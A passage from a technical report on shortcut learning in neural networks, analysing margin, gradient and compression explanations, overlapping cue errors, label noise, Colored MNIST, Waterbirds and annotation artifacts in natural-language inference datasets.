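Here the classifier uses the core cue on its exceptions, but only as much as those few examples require, which is somewhere between learning the cue and memorising the examples. Whether more data would help depends on how the required weight grows with the number of examples. If it keeps rising as some power of that number, the ratio depends only on the share of exceptions, and 5 million photographs are no better than 5,000. If it levels off once the photographs cover most kinds of cow, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of exceptions grows, and the shortcut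 loses its advantage. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the growth in their datasets but did not explain it, so their result doesn't show which happens.

The second cause, statistical skew, appears even with the four points. The largest-margin rule ignores the background, but gradient descent approaches that rule very slowly. At the start, all examples have the same loss and the agreeing ones are in the majority, so the first steps put weight on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's score, as a fraction of the core cue's score, shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and is at most of the order of

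log(λ/(1 − λ)) / ln t.

For the exponential loss they analyse, the best score for the shortcut is again half of log(λ/(1 − λ)), as in the networks of Qiu and colleagues. The core score grows only logarithmically with training time, so halving the shortcut's fraction requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The formula does not include the number of exceptions.

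One experiment tested whether the share of exceptions matters by itself in neural networks. The first training set contained two copies of the same images, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. The second set repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new point to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. Both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 relied more on the shortcut when trained on the second set. Because the exceptions were identical in the two sets, their share alone affected how much the networks relied on the shortcut.

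### The price of a rule in weights

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model that had fewer weights than training examples. Each of the 1,000 training examples had 300 input values. One, the core cue, was the label itself. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large, which was right 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model got every training example right, but on new examples its accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

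Puli and colleagues explain this by the preference for large margins, and a rough calculation shows the idea. The core cue needs a weight of 1 to bring every example to a score of 1. A shortcut that is B times as large needs a weight of only 1/B to do the same for the agreeing examples. This puts each exception at −1, so the noise inputs have to add 2. With d noise inputs, adding 2 to one exception takes a squared weight of about 4/d. For k exceptions, the squared weights to compare are

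1/B² + 4k/d for the shortcut with memorisation, and 1 for the core cue.

The number of exceptions relative to the number of inputs available for memorising them matters here, and the size of the training set does not. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If they all behaved like independent noise and B were 10, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions would require a squared weight norm of 0.34 with 250 exceptions and 326 with 250,000. The largest-margin rule would therefore memorise the exceptions when there were 250 and learn the core cue when there were 250,000.

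The rough calculation ignores overlap between the noise in different examples, which the proof by Puli and colleagues has to handle. They show that the largest-margin rule gives the shortcut more influence than the core cue if the exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the data, d is at least some constant times k·log(3n) for n examples, and B is large enough. They don't give the constants. For their experiment, the rough calculation gives 1.35, which slightly favours the core cue, but the trained model followed the shortcut. Training may have stopped far from the largest-margin rule, in which case the slow convergence that Nagarajan and colleagues describe would explain the result better than the margin argument.

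As a remedy, Puli and colleagues change the loss so that it rises again once an example's score passes a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear setting with fewer inputs than examples, a rule with equal margins can use only the core cue. They tried four such losses, including the spectral decoupling penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over two random starts, was 70.8% with ordinary training and between 75.9% and 80.5% with these losses. Results on CelebA and CivilComments also improved. The gains don't identify the cause, because the starvation argument also implies that penalising large scores will help.

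### The cue that leads at the start

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for which cue a network learns first:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, the same quantity as λ, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core cue. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of agreeing examples minus the share of exceptions. At α = 0.95 this factor is 0.9, so the shortcut leads if it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the core cue. The shortcut has to be more than twice as strong at α = 0.75 and more than ten times as strong at α = 0.55.

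The condition multiplies correlation strength by ease, and has the same form as Qiu and colleagues' comparison of initial gradients. When it holds, the expected loss early in training is below log 2, the loss of an undecided network, on every agreeing example and above log 2 on every exception. Fazla and Hashemi prove this for very wide networks whose weights barely move, on a simple statistical model of the data. They deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, so nobody can yet assign a value of β to a feature such as a lake or a bird and check the inequality.

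More importantly, the theorem covers only early training, before memorisation becomes relevant. It describes which cue is ahead at that point, and the network may later learn the core cue from the exceptions or memorise them individually. The theorem's condition doesn't depend on the number of exceptions.

### The price of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do give the number of examples a central role. They treat learning as compression. Suppose someone has to transmit all the training labels to a person who already has the pictures. The sender can first describe a rule and then send corrections wherever the rule predicts badly. The best rule is the one with the lowest total:

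total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example.

N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of extra bits the sender needs per label when using this rule instead of the true probabilities. The sender describes the rule only once but sends the extra bits for every example, so a complicated but accurate rule gives a shorter total message than a simpler, less accurate one if N is large enough.

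Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule based on background takes 200 bits to describe and a rule based on shape takes 2,000. If shape always gives the right label, its excess is zero. If background is right 95% of the time, its excess is 0.29 of a bit per photograph, as calculated in the first section. With N photographs, shape gives the shorter total description when 0.29 × N exceeds 1,800. The switch therefore happens at about 6,300 photographs. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlation strengths.

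| Background right in | Excess bits per photograph | Photographs needed before shape is cheaper | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3,800 | 380 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 6,300 | 310 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 22,300 | 220 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 158,000 | 160 |

The total needed rises more than sixtyfold from top to bottom, while the number of exceptions needed falls by a factor of three. For an ideal compressor, a few hundred exceptions are enough in this example, almost regardless of how many agreeing photographs surround them. With a 95% background and 5,000 photographs, the corrections take about 1,430 bits, which is about what it takes to record which 250 photographs break the rule. This is less than the 1,800 extra bits for shape, so the compressor memorises the exceptions. With 5 million photographs, the corrections take 1.4 million bits, and the compressor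 learns shape.

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks behave like this when classifying images of handwritten digits as at least 5 or below 5. They first measured the description length of each cue on its own by shuffling all the others. Their method was much like Lovering and colleagues', but counted only the loss above its final level. They then trained new networks on the full images with different values of N, and measured reliance on each cue by shuffling it alone in the test images.

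In scenario A, the digit always determined the label, and the ink colour predicted it correctly in 75% of examples. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more. Extra data made them more robust, as people who emphasise exceptions would expect.

Scenario B gave the opposite result. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, which capped the digit's accuracy at 85%. The training data came in equal parts from two sources in which colour had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 patterns specific to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source and then predict every label correctly from the colour. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate N and moved to the patterns at large N. More data made them less robust here because the shortcut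 was harder to learn and more accurate than the digit.

When the experiment was repeated with different amounts of noise in the cues and different numbers of patterns, the training-set size at which the rule with the shortest description changed had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which the networks changed which cue they relied on. That is an unusually good quantitative prediction for this field. Unlike an ideal compressor, the networks switched gradually and used some of both cues near the switching point.

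The test covers only a modest part of the dispute, though. Marty and colleagues used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and stopped training when improvement stalled, which probably limits how far the networks memorise individual images. They did not test anything like the wide networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to fit every example, which are the harder case for the compression account. They also state that their theory so far compares rules that use entirely separate cues, some of them perfectly predictive. Real tasks, they write, usually involve several partially predictive cues that interact, and a learner might then blend them without any one becoming dominant.

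In their 2023 workshop paper *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias*, Gong and Fu studied the bias towards simple, noisy cues that Shah and colleagues had found. Enlarging the training set reduced this bias less than balancing the parts of the data distribution, distorting the simple cue or finding good starting weights did.

The settings could account for much of the difference. Gong and Fu compared remedies, and a remedy can work but still rank below another. In the invented example, moving from 5% to 50% exceptions raises the excess from 0.29 of a bit to a full bit, which has the same effect as 3.5 times the data. Doubling the training set would therefore look weak compared with balancing it, even for an ideal compressor. More data would also change little if the original and enlarged sets were on the same side of the switching point. Confirming this would require knowing how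 many bits it takes to describe each cue in their data. The effect of the starting weights is harder to reconcile, because an ideal compressor chooses the rule with the shortest total description wherever it starts. If a different start changes which cue a network uses, part of the outcome depends on the path of training rather than on total description length.

### Changing the number and the share separately

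These accounts disagree about whether the share or the number of exceptions matters because most experiments change both at once. In the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, for example, the training set always had 3,000 examples, so a larger share always meant more exceptions. Using training sets of different sizes would separate the two, as in the following grid, which gives the total number of examples in each set.

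| | 0.5% exceptions | 5% exceptions | 50% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 exceptions | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 2,500 exceptions | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 25,000 exceptions | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |

The share varies across each row while the number of exceptions stays fixed, and the reverse is true down each column. The total is the same in the three sets of 50,000.

If the share of exceptions determines whether a network learns from them, as the formula for statistical skew implies, accuracy on new exceptions should vary along each row and hardly change down the columns. If their number relative to the network's capacity matters instead, as in the margin calculation, accuracy should improve down the columns, and a larger network should need more exceptions before it improves because it can memorise more. More surprisingly, the compression account predicts that adding agreeing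 examples to a fixed set of 250 exceptions, as happens along a row, should slightly favour the core cue, because it takes more bits to specify which examples are the exceptions. In the CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, removing agreeing examples helped, which conflicts with this prediction unless network size or training length explains the difference.

As a control, each training set would need a second set of the same size in which the shortcut is uninformative, since 500 examples may be too few to learn the core cue under any conditions. The number of training steps should be the same for every set, because a fixed number of passes would give the largest set 10,000 times as many steps as the smallest. The added agreeing examples should be new pictures in one version and repeated pictures in another, to separate geometric from statistical skew. Each version should be used to train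 at least one network too small to fit all the exceptions and one large enough to fit them easily. For each network, the experimenter would record accuracy on the training exceptions, accuracy on new exceptions, and decodability of the core cue. A network that has memorised its exceptions should do well only on those, while one that has learned from them should also do well on new ones.

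## What happens when both cues are partial and their errors overlap

The grid of training sets just described counts exceptions to the shortcut and assumes that the core cue is right in all of them, which may not hold in natural data. Of 250 photographs in which the background points to the wrong animal, some will be blurred and some mislabeled. If the shape doesn't match the label either, the photograph counts as an exception but can't teach a network to use shape. So when the core cue is imperfect, how often the two cues are wrong together matters as well as how often each is wrong.

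### Three meanings of redundancy

Researchers use "redundant" for three situations. So far, this report has called two cues redundant when the shortcut repeats the core cue's information about the label.

A shortcut can also be redundant because it appears in many places in the input, as when grass fills thousands of pixels and each patch gives the same evidence. Suppose a linear classifier receives m identical copies of the background cue, each with its own weight. Every training step moves all m weights, so their sum grows m times as fast as a single weight would. The copies add no information about the label, but they have the same effect as multiplying a single copy by √m. This kind of redundancy is therefore a form of availability, like the larger circles used by Hermann and colleagues.

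Several shortcuts can overlap. Grass, a fence and a farm building may all accompany cows. If the three always appear together, they amount to one shortcut, but if they fail on different photographs, together they are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

### The signal that remains

For the first kind of redundancy, a short calculation shows how much the network can still gain from the core cue. Code the label y, the core cue c and the shortcut s as +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. Three averages describe the data:

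a = E[y·c], b = E[y·s], r = E[c·s].

As with the correlation coefficients in the first section, agreement in 90% of examples gives a value of 0.8.

Suppose a linear classifier has learned only the shortcut, with weight w. Its average squared error, E[(y − ws)²], is lowest at w = b, so the part of the label still unexplained is y − bs. The gradient on a weight that reads the core cue is proportional to

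E[c·(y − bs)] = a − br.

Without the shortcut it would have been a, so the shortcut removes br, the part of the core cue's agreement with the label that the classifier already gets from the shortcut.

If the core cue is perfect, then a = 1 and r = b, so the signal is 1 − b² = 4λ(1 − λ). Qiu and colleagues derived the same factor for cross-entropy. The factors match exactly because a network that has fitted the shortcut under cross-entropy leaves the same unexplained part, scaled by one half.

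If the core cue is imperfect but the two cues make their errors independently given the label, then r = ab and the signal is a(1 − b²), so the same fraction remains as with a perfect core cue. Overlapping errors raise r and lower the signal, which reaches zero when r = a/b. This can happen only if the shortcut is at least as accurate as the core cue. If the core cue is more accurate, the signal never falls below (a − b)(1 + b).

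### A 90% core cue and a 95% shortcut

Suppose shape predicts the correct label for 900 of 1,000 photographs, and background does for 950. The table shows three ways their errors could overlap.

| | Errors never coincide | Errors independent | Background wrong only where shape is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 855 | 900 |
| Only background right | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Only shape right | 50 | 45 | 0 |
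| Both wrong | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Signal left for shape, a − br | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Final weight on shape | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Final weight on background | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Information shape adds to background, bits per photograph | 0.149 | 0.115 | 0.004 |

Each photograph on which both cues fail lowers the signal by 0.0036, so the signal reaches zero once the shape cue also fails on 47 of the 50 exceptions. If we knew only the two cues' accuracies and used 4λ(1 − λ), we would expect 19% of the original signal to remain, but none remains in the last column.

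The small negative weight on shape in the last column is correct. In that case, the background is always right when the two cues disagree, but both are wrong one time in 19 when they agree. A shape cue that disagrees with the background is therefore slight evidence that the background is right.

In all three columns, the best classifier predicts the label the background indicates on every photograph and is right 95% of the time. Shape changes only its confidence. It would get every cow on sand wrong, giving a worst-group accuracy of zero, even if it had learned shape perfectly. This is partly because the cues are coded as +1 or −1, which discards the difference between a sharp picture of a cow and a blurred one. With graded cues, like those of Hermann and colleagues, the best classifier can follow shape over background when the shape is very clear.

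### When using the shortcut is statistically right

Now suppose shape is right in 90% of photographs and the background in 80%, with independent errors. Of 1,000 photographs, the cues agree in 740 and are right in 720 of these (97%). They disagree in the other 260, and shape is right in 180 of these (69%).

A classifier that used only shape would be 90% confident every time, which is too cautious when the background agrees with the shape and too confident when it disagrees. Using the background as well lowers the best achievable cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.36 bits per photograph, so training will favour some use of it. This also helps on new photographs from the same source, though it never changes the predicted class. If an experimenter swapped the backgrounds at random, the scores would change but accuracy would stay at 90%, so the accuracy test would not detect reliance on the shortcut,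 while the score comparison of Shah and colleagues would.

Adding a second 80% shortcut, such as a fence that fails independently of the grass, changes the best classifier's predictions. When the two shortcuts agree with each other and contradict the shape, a 90% core cue, they are right 64% of the time, so the best classifier follows them. A network that does the same on those photographs has not suppressed the shape cue.

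Arjovsky and colleagues gave a regression example of the same problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the outcome Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²·X₂/(σ² + 1).

At σ² = 10, this gives the cause, X₁, a weight of 0.09 and the consequence, X₂, a weight of 0.91, because X₂ is a less noisy record of Y. The prediction is optimal for the training data, but its error can grow without limit if something else starts to determine X₂. A single training set isn't enough to detect this risk, so Arjovsky and colleagues compare training sets collected under different conditions. When σ² is 20, the weight on X₂ rises to 0.95, whereas a regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 at both values of σ².

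### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST applies this idea to images and is one of the few planted benchmarks whose core cue is only partly predictive. The digit is an imperfect cue because the researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random. They then match the digit's color to the resulting label in most training images but in only 10% of test images.

The colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images, so its correlation with the label is b = 0.7, while the digit's is a = 0.5. The colour depends on the final label and not on the digit, so the two cues' errors are independent given the label. Their correlation is therefore r = 0.35, which leaves the digit a signal of 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.255. This is about half of its original signal, compared with a fifth for the 95% background. If suppression were the only obstacle, a network should learn the digits fairly easily here.

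Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on the pooled data in the ordinary way. It scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0% on the test images, close to the ceiling of 75%.

The best possible predictor for the training data would have scored even lower on the test images, so the network's low score doesn't show that training suppressed learning of the digits. When the cues conflict in the training data, the colour is right 65% of the time, so the best predictor always follows the colour and scores 10% on the test images. A network that scores 23.7% must be following the digit in roughly a fifth of the conflicts, assuming it uses only these two cues. Its training accuracy of 91.1% is also above the 85% that can be reached from colour and digit alone, so it had memorised some of the flipped labels. The experiment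 shows that ordinary training follows a cue that will reverse, as any method that fits the training data well must.

Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, raised the test score to 68.4%. They also tested the penalised network on blank images that kept only the ink colour. It scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so it had learned the colour too. But the ordinary network was almost completely certain of its answers on these images, while the penalised one was much less certain, so the digit could outweigh the colour when it was present.

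The penalty did more than undo suppression. The penalised network's training accuracy was 70.0%, below the 85% it could have reached using colour alone, and on the reasoning above it sided with the digit in about nine conflicts out of ten, even though colour was the more reliable cue in the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method with access to the test images, as is usual on this benchmark, and they caution that the results are only a probe of how far the penalty can control what a network learns.

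### Wrong labels

In Colored MNIST, the researchers corrupt the label first and then choose the colour based on it. In natural data, the label error often comes last, when an annotator mislabels an existing photograph, so both cues tend to be wrong on the same picture.

Suppose shape always identifies the animal, the background fits the animal 95% of the time, and annotators mislabel 10% of the photographs at random. Measured against the recorded labels, shape is right for 90% of the photographs and the background for 86%. The signal for shape that survives is 19%, the same as without the labelling errors, because r is still 0.9 and a and b have shrunk by the same factor. Putting 86% into 4λ(1 − λ) would wrongly give 48%. Random mislabelling therefore makes a natural shortcut look weaker than it is.

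Ye, Zou and Zhang studied noise of this general kind in *Freeze then Train*. Their theory covers a linear network with two layers and fewer hidden units than inputs, trained with squared loss on unlimited data. If η_core² and η_spu² are the variances of the noise in the core cue and in the shortcut, the loss is lowest when the network gives the core cue a share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight. With σ² and 1 as the variances, this is the weight on X₁ in the example by Arjovsky and colleagues.

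The formula matters for retraining the last layer because the network has mixed the two cues in its hidden units, and a new last layer has to scale up the mixture to recover the full strength of the core cue. This also scales up the shortcut, which by then contributes only noise. Little scaling is needed if α is close to 1. When the core cue is less noisy than the shortcut, the error after retraining eventually exceeds the best possible error by a fraction of at most η_core²/η_spu². When the core cue is noisier, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that can grow with the same ratio.

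One study flipped labels in a two-image dataset similar to MNIST-CIFAR to set the error rates of the core cue (vehicle type) and the digit separately, from 0% to 20%, in 25 combinations. It started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and compared accuracy after last-layer retraining, with and without first training the network on the dataset. When the core cue was less noisy than the digit, this training improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points. The benefit shrank as the core cue got noisier or the digit more reliable, and at the other extreme training lowered accuracy by 12 points.

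In the Waterbirds experiment, the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 10% while the background stayed right 95% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy on correctly labeled test data after the last layer was retrained on balanced data. The second column is a − br, calculated from the experiment's procedure.

| Wrong labels | Signal left for the bird | Network trained on Waterbirds | Pretrained network only | Effect of training, in points |
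|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 | 95.0% | 93.2% | +1.8 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 93.6% | 92.9% | +0.7 |
| 4% | 0.11 | 92.8% | 92.6% | +0.2 |
| 6% | 0.07 | 90.8% | 93.0% | −2.2 |
| 8% | 0.03 | 88.5% | 92.7% | −4.2 |
| 10% | −0.01 | 87.6% | 93.1% | −5.5 |

Ye and colleagues took this as support for their threshold, since training became harmful at 6% noise, just above the background's error rate of 5%. But their way of adding noise also changed how the two cues' errors overlapped. To keep the background 95% predictive, they flipped equal numbers of labels among ordinary pictures and among exceptions. At 10% noise, this means flipping the label of every original exception, so the background now matches the label in all of them. The new exceptions are ordinary pictures with a wrong label, in which the bird and the background are both misleading. No exceptions remain in which the bird is right, as in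 the last column of the earlier table. Had the errors been independent, the signal would have been 0.15 instead of −0.01. The Waterbirds result therefore combines a noisier core cue with the worst possible overlap, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

The result is still good evidence of suppression in the representation. The pretrained network stayed at about 93% throughout, even though its new last layer also learned from noisy labels, so the information about birds was there before training and became less accessible. Wrong labels might damage a representation even without a shortcut, but the two-image experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training helped there when the core cue was noisy and the shortcut was noisier.

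The CelebA results fit less well. Ye and colleagues removed dark-haired women from the training set until gender predicted the wrong label in 6% of examples, then added label noise as before. The benefit of training fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 but was still positive at 10% noise, well past the threshold. The signal calculation doesn't explain the difference either, because it gives about 0.03 both there and on Waterbirds at 8% noise, where training made results 4.2 points worse.

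### How long the core cue has to wait

A positive signal means the core cue will eventually be worth learning, but a small signal can delay that learning for a long time. Zhang, Latham and Saxe calculated the delay in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) for deep linear networks that receive two kinds of input, such as images and sound, and come to rely on one. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear units. It can compute only a linear rule, but it learns that rule in stages, as a nonlinear network does.

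For whole groups of inputs A and B, the signal left for B once the network has fitted A is

Σ_yB − Σ_yA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB,

where each Σ is a matrix of correlations between the quantities in its subscript. When each group is a single ±1 cue, this reduces to a − br. Suppose each input has its own path through two layers, the paths join only at the output, and all weights start very small. If the shortcut has the larger starting signal, the time to learn the core cue, relative to the time to learn the shortcut, is

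1 + (starting signal of the shortcut − starting signal of the core cue) / (signal left for the core cue).

The numerator appears because the weights on both cues start tiny, and the core cue's weight falls behind by an amount that depends on the gap between the cues. It then has to grow the rest of the way at the reduced rate.

With the 90% shape and the 95% background, the starting signals are 0.8 and 0.9. If the errors are independent, the network takes 1.7 times as long to learn shape as to learn the background. If the background is wrong only where shape is wrong, it takes 11 times as long, and all the network learns about shape is the small negative weight. Doubling the scale of the background raises its starting signal to 1.8 but doesn't change the signal left for shape, so the two ratios become 7.6 and 101. In this model, ease of learning and overlap amplify each other's effect. This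 supports the view that correlation strength alone can't predict what a network learns. As the two inputs approach perfect correlation, the delay grows without limit.

The network also overweights the background until it learns to use shape. When the two cues' errors are independent, the background's weight is 0.9 while it is the only cue in use and falls to 0.67 once the network uses shape too. Measuring reliance early in training would therefore overestimate the final reliance on the background.

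Zhang and colleagues found that the delay is longer the later the two paths join, and that it can become permanent when the network has more parameters than the data can determine. The dependence on where the paths join makes the result harder to apply to photographs. Animal and background enter an image network together and share its first layers, which should shorten the delay. But Qiu and colleagues found separate units for core cue and shortcut in small networks, and these would act more like separate paths.

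Psychologists had described competition of this kind long before. Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s that rats which had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light that later accompanied the noise, an effect known as blocking. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a rule in which every cue present on a trial learns from the same error:

change in Vᵢ = αᵢβ(M − total V of the cues present).

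Vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the shock, M is the maximum the shock can support, αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the shock. Once the noise alone brings the total association to M, the error is zero and the light gains nothing. The rule is gradient descent on a squared error, and a perfect shortcut learned first likewise leaves a − br = 0. The rule also separates two influences on shortcut learning, since αᵢ corresponds to availability and the error depends on how well the other cues predict the shock. Blocked rats did learn about the light if the shock became stronger when the light was introduced, because the noise no longer fully predicted the shock. Similarly, exceptions to a shortcut leave an error from which a network can learn the other feature.

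### Several shortcuts at once

Natural images rarely contain just one shortcut. Li and colleagues showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, leaves measuring how shortcuts affect one another to future research, and notes that this is harder when the shortcuts aren't known in advance.

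The signal calculation extends to this case. Suppose there are m shortcuts, each with the same agreement b with the label, and all errors are independent given the label. After the network has fitted all m, the fraction of the core cue's signal that survives is

(1 − b²) / (1 + (m − 1)b²).

| Number of 80% shortcuts | Signal left if they fail independently | Signal left if they are exact copies |
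|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

Ten weak shortcuts that fail on different photographs together leave less signal for the core cue than a single 95% shortcut, which leaves 0.19. A researcher who checked each of the ten separately would conclude that none mattered much.

The same algebra suggests when the effect that Li and colleagues found should be large. With a 90% core cue and two 80% shortcuts that fail independently, removing one shortcut from the data raises the other's weight in the best linear rule from 0.24 to 0.28, and raises the core cue's weight by the same proportion, from 0.57 to 0.67. If the two shortcuts instead agree in 95% of photographs, the remaining shortcut's weight rises from 0.15 to 0.28, while the core cue's rises only from 0.66 to 0.67. The remaining shortcut gains almost all of the removed shortcut's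 weight. A large increase in reliance on a second shortcut may therefore mean only that the two were near copies. Checking this requires measuring how often the shortcuts agree, because their separate strengths don't determine it.

### Cues that only work together

The analysis above uses averages of pairs. The compression account of Marty and colleagues uses bits of information, which makes it better suited to partial cues, but they have so far worked it out only for rules that use separate cues. The invented figures from earlier, 200 bits to describe a background rule and 2,000 for a shape rule, can illustrate what an extension to combined rules might predict. For the 90% shape and the 95% background, a rule that uses both cues takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. If the errors are independent, shape saves 0.115 bits per photograph, and the combined rule gives the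 shorter total description after about 17,000 photographs. If the background is wrong only where shape is wrong, shape saves 0.004 bits per photograph, and the combined rule needs more than 500,000 photographs to give the shorter total. With overlapping errors, a dataset of ordinary size may therefore be too small for learning shape to shorten the total description.

The averages also miss cues that predict the label only in combination, as the ink colour and the edge pixels did in scenario B of Marty and colleagues. Each cue alone has a starting signal of zero, and its signal is still zero after the network has fitted the other. A search for shortcuts that tests one property at a time would have missed both.

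## What has been measured on natural text and images

How much a core cue can add to a shortcut depends on how often each one fails and whether they fail together. In natural data, researchers have to measure both, then test separately whether the shortcut made the network learn the core cue less well. They have measured natural shortcuts fairly well in text and less consistently in images, but there is much less evidence on whether those shortcuts suppress core cues.

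### Guessing the answer from half the question

Natural-language inference, the task behind MultiNLI, allows the cleanest measurement of shortcuts. A model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone almost never determines the answer, so a classifier that does well without seeing the premise must be using shortcuts. Researchers can therefore measure all the shortcuts in the hypothesis together without identifying any of them.

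Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, did this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a sentence. They used MultiNLI and SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions. They split each test set into the sentence pairs that fastText classified correctly and those it got wrong, then tested three models that take both sentences as input. The table gives results for the best of the three, a 2018 network called DIIN.

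| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| DIIN, all test pairs | 86.5% | 77.0% |
| DIIN, pairs that fastText got right | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| DIIN, pairs that fastText got wrong | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The fastText scores are a lower bound on the strength of the shortcuts, because better classifiers can score higher. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model that saw only the hypothesis got 72% on SNLI.

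Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on these shortcuts. The table supports some reliance, but a model that always gave the same label as fastText would have scored 0% in the last row, so DIIN was clearly using the premise as well. Its lower score on those pairs could also mean that they are harder, or that more of them are mislabeled. Looking at which wrong labels DIIN chose would help to separate these explanations. Each pair has two wrong labels, one of which fastText chose. If the pairs were merely harder, DIIN's mistakes should be split about equally between the two, but if it followed the shortcut, they should mostly match fastText's.

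The shortcuts came from how crowd workers wrote the data. Each worker received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Many contradicted the premise by adding a negation, wrote an entailment by swapping a specific word for a general one, and made a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Length became a cue too, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total are neutral, compared with a third of all hypotheses.

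Other datasets have the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. The problem can be worse when a language model writes the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. The 2024 study of hypothesis-only biases also tested its BERT model, trained on SNLI hypotheses, on hypotheses written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 88%, compared with 72% on SNLI itself, so GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same patterns as the crowd workers', but more consistently.

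### A strong rule that seldom applies

Most of the individual shortcuts behind these totals are weak. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they are associated with each label. Each of the top five words for contradiction in MultiNLI appears in 0.1% to 7.6% of the contradictions. A researcher who checked the shortcuts one by one would miss their combined effect, as in the earlier calculation with ten weak shortcuts.

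Some rules are very reliable but rarely apply. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. If the three labels are equally common, a pair with this overlap is an entailment about 96% of the time. But only 3% of pairs have it, so the rule would add just two percentage points to the accuracy of a classifier that otherwise guessed. The 96% is therefore not comparable to the reliability of the planted backgrounds in Waterbirds, which are informative in every picture.

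McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of its words. The rule applied to about 0.6% of the MultiNLI training set, where it was right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261. They then built a test set, HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it fail half the time. The narrower versions apply when the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause from it. For example, "The nurse near the pilot sneezed" contains "the pilot sneezed", and "If the nurse left, the pilot stayed" contains "the nurse left", but neither conclusion follows. BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, labelled most of the test pairs as entailments and did far worse than chance on the pairs where the rules fail.

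That failure looks large for a rule that covers only 0.6% of the data. One likely reason is that every pair of sentences has some degree of word overlap, and complete overlap is just the extreme case. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that labelled pairs with high overlap as entailments, middling overlap as contradictions and low overlap as neutral had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 57.0%. Guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%. After the dataset was filtered, the rule still scored 54.1% on the normal version and 39.7% on a version meant to be hard. Counting only the pairs with complete overlap can therefore badly understate the shortcut.

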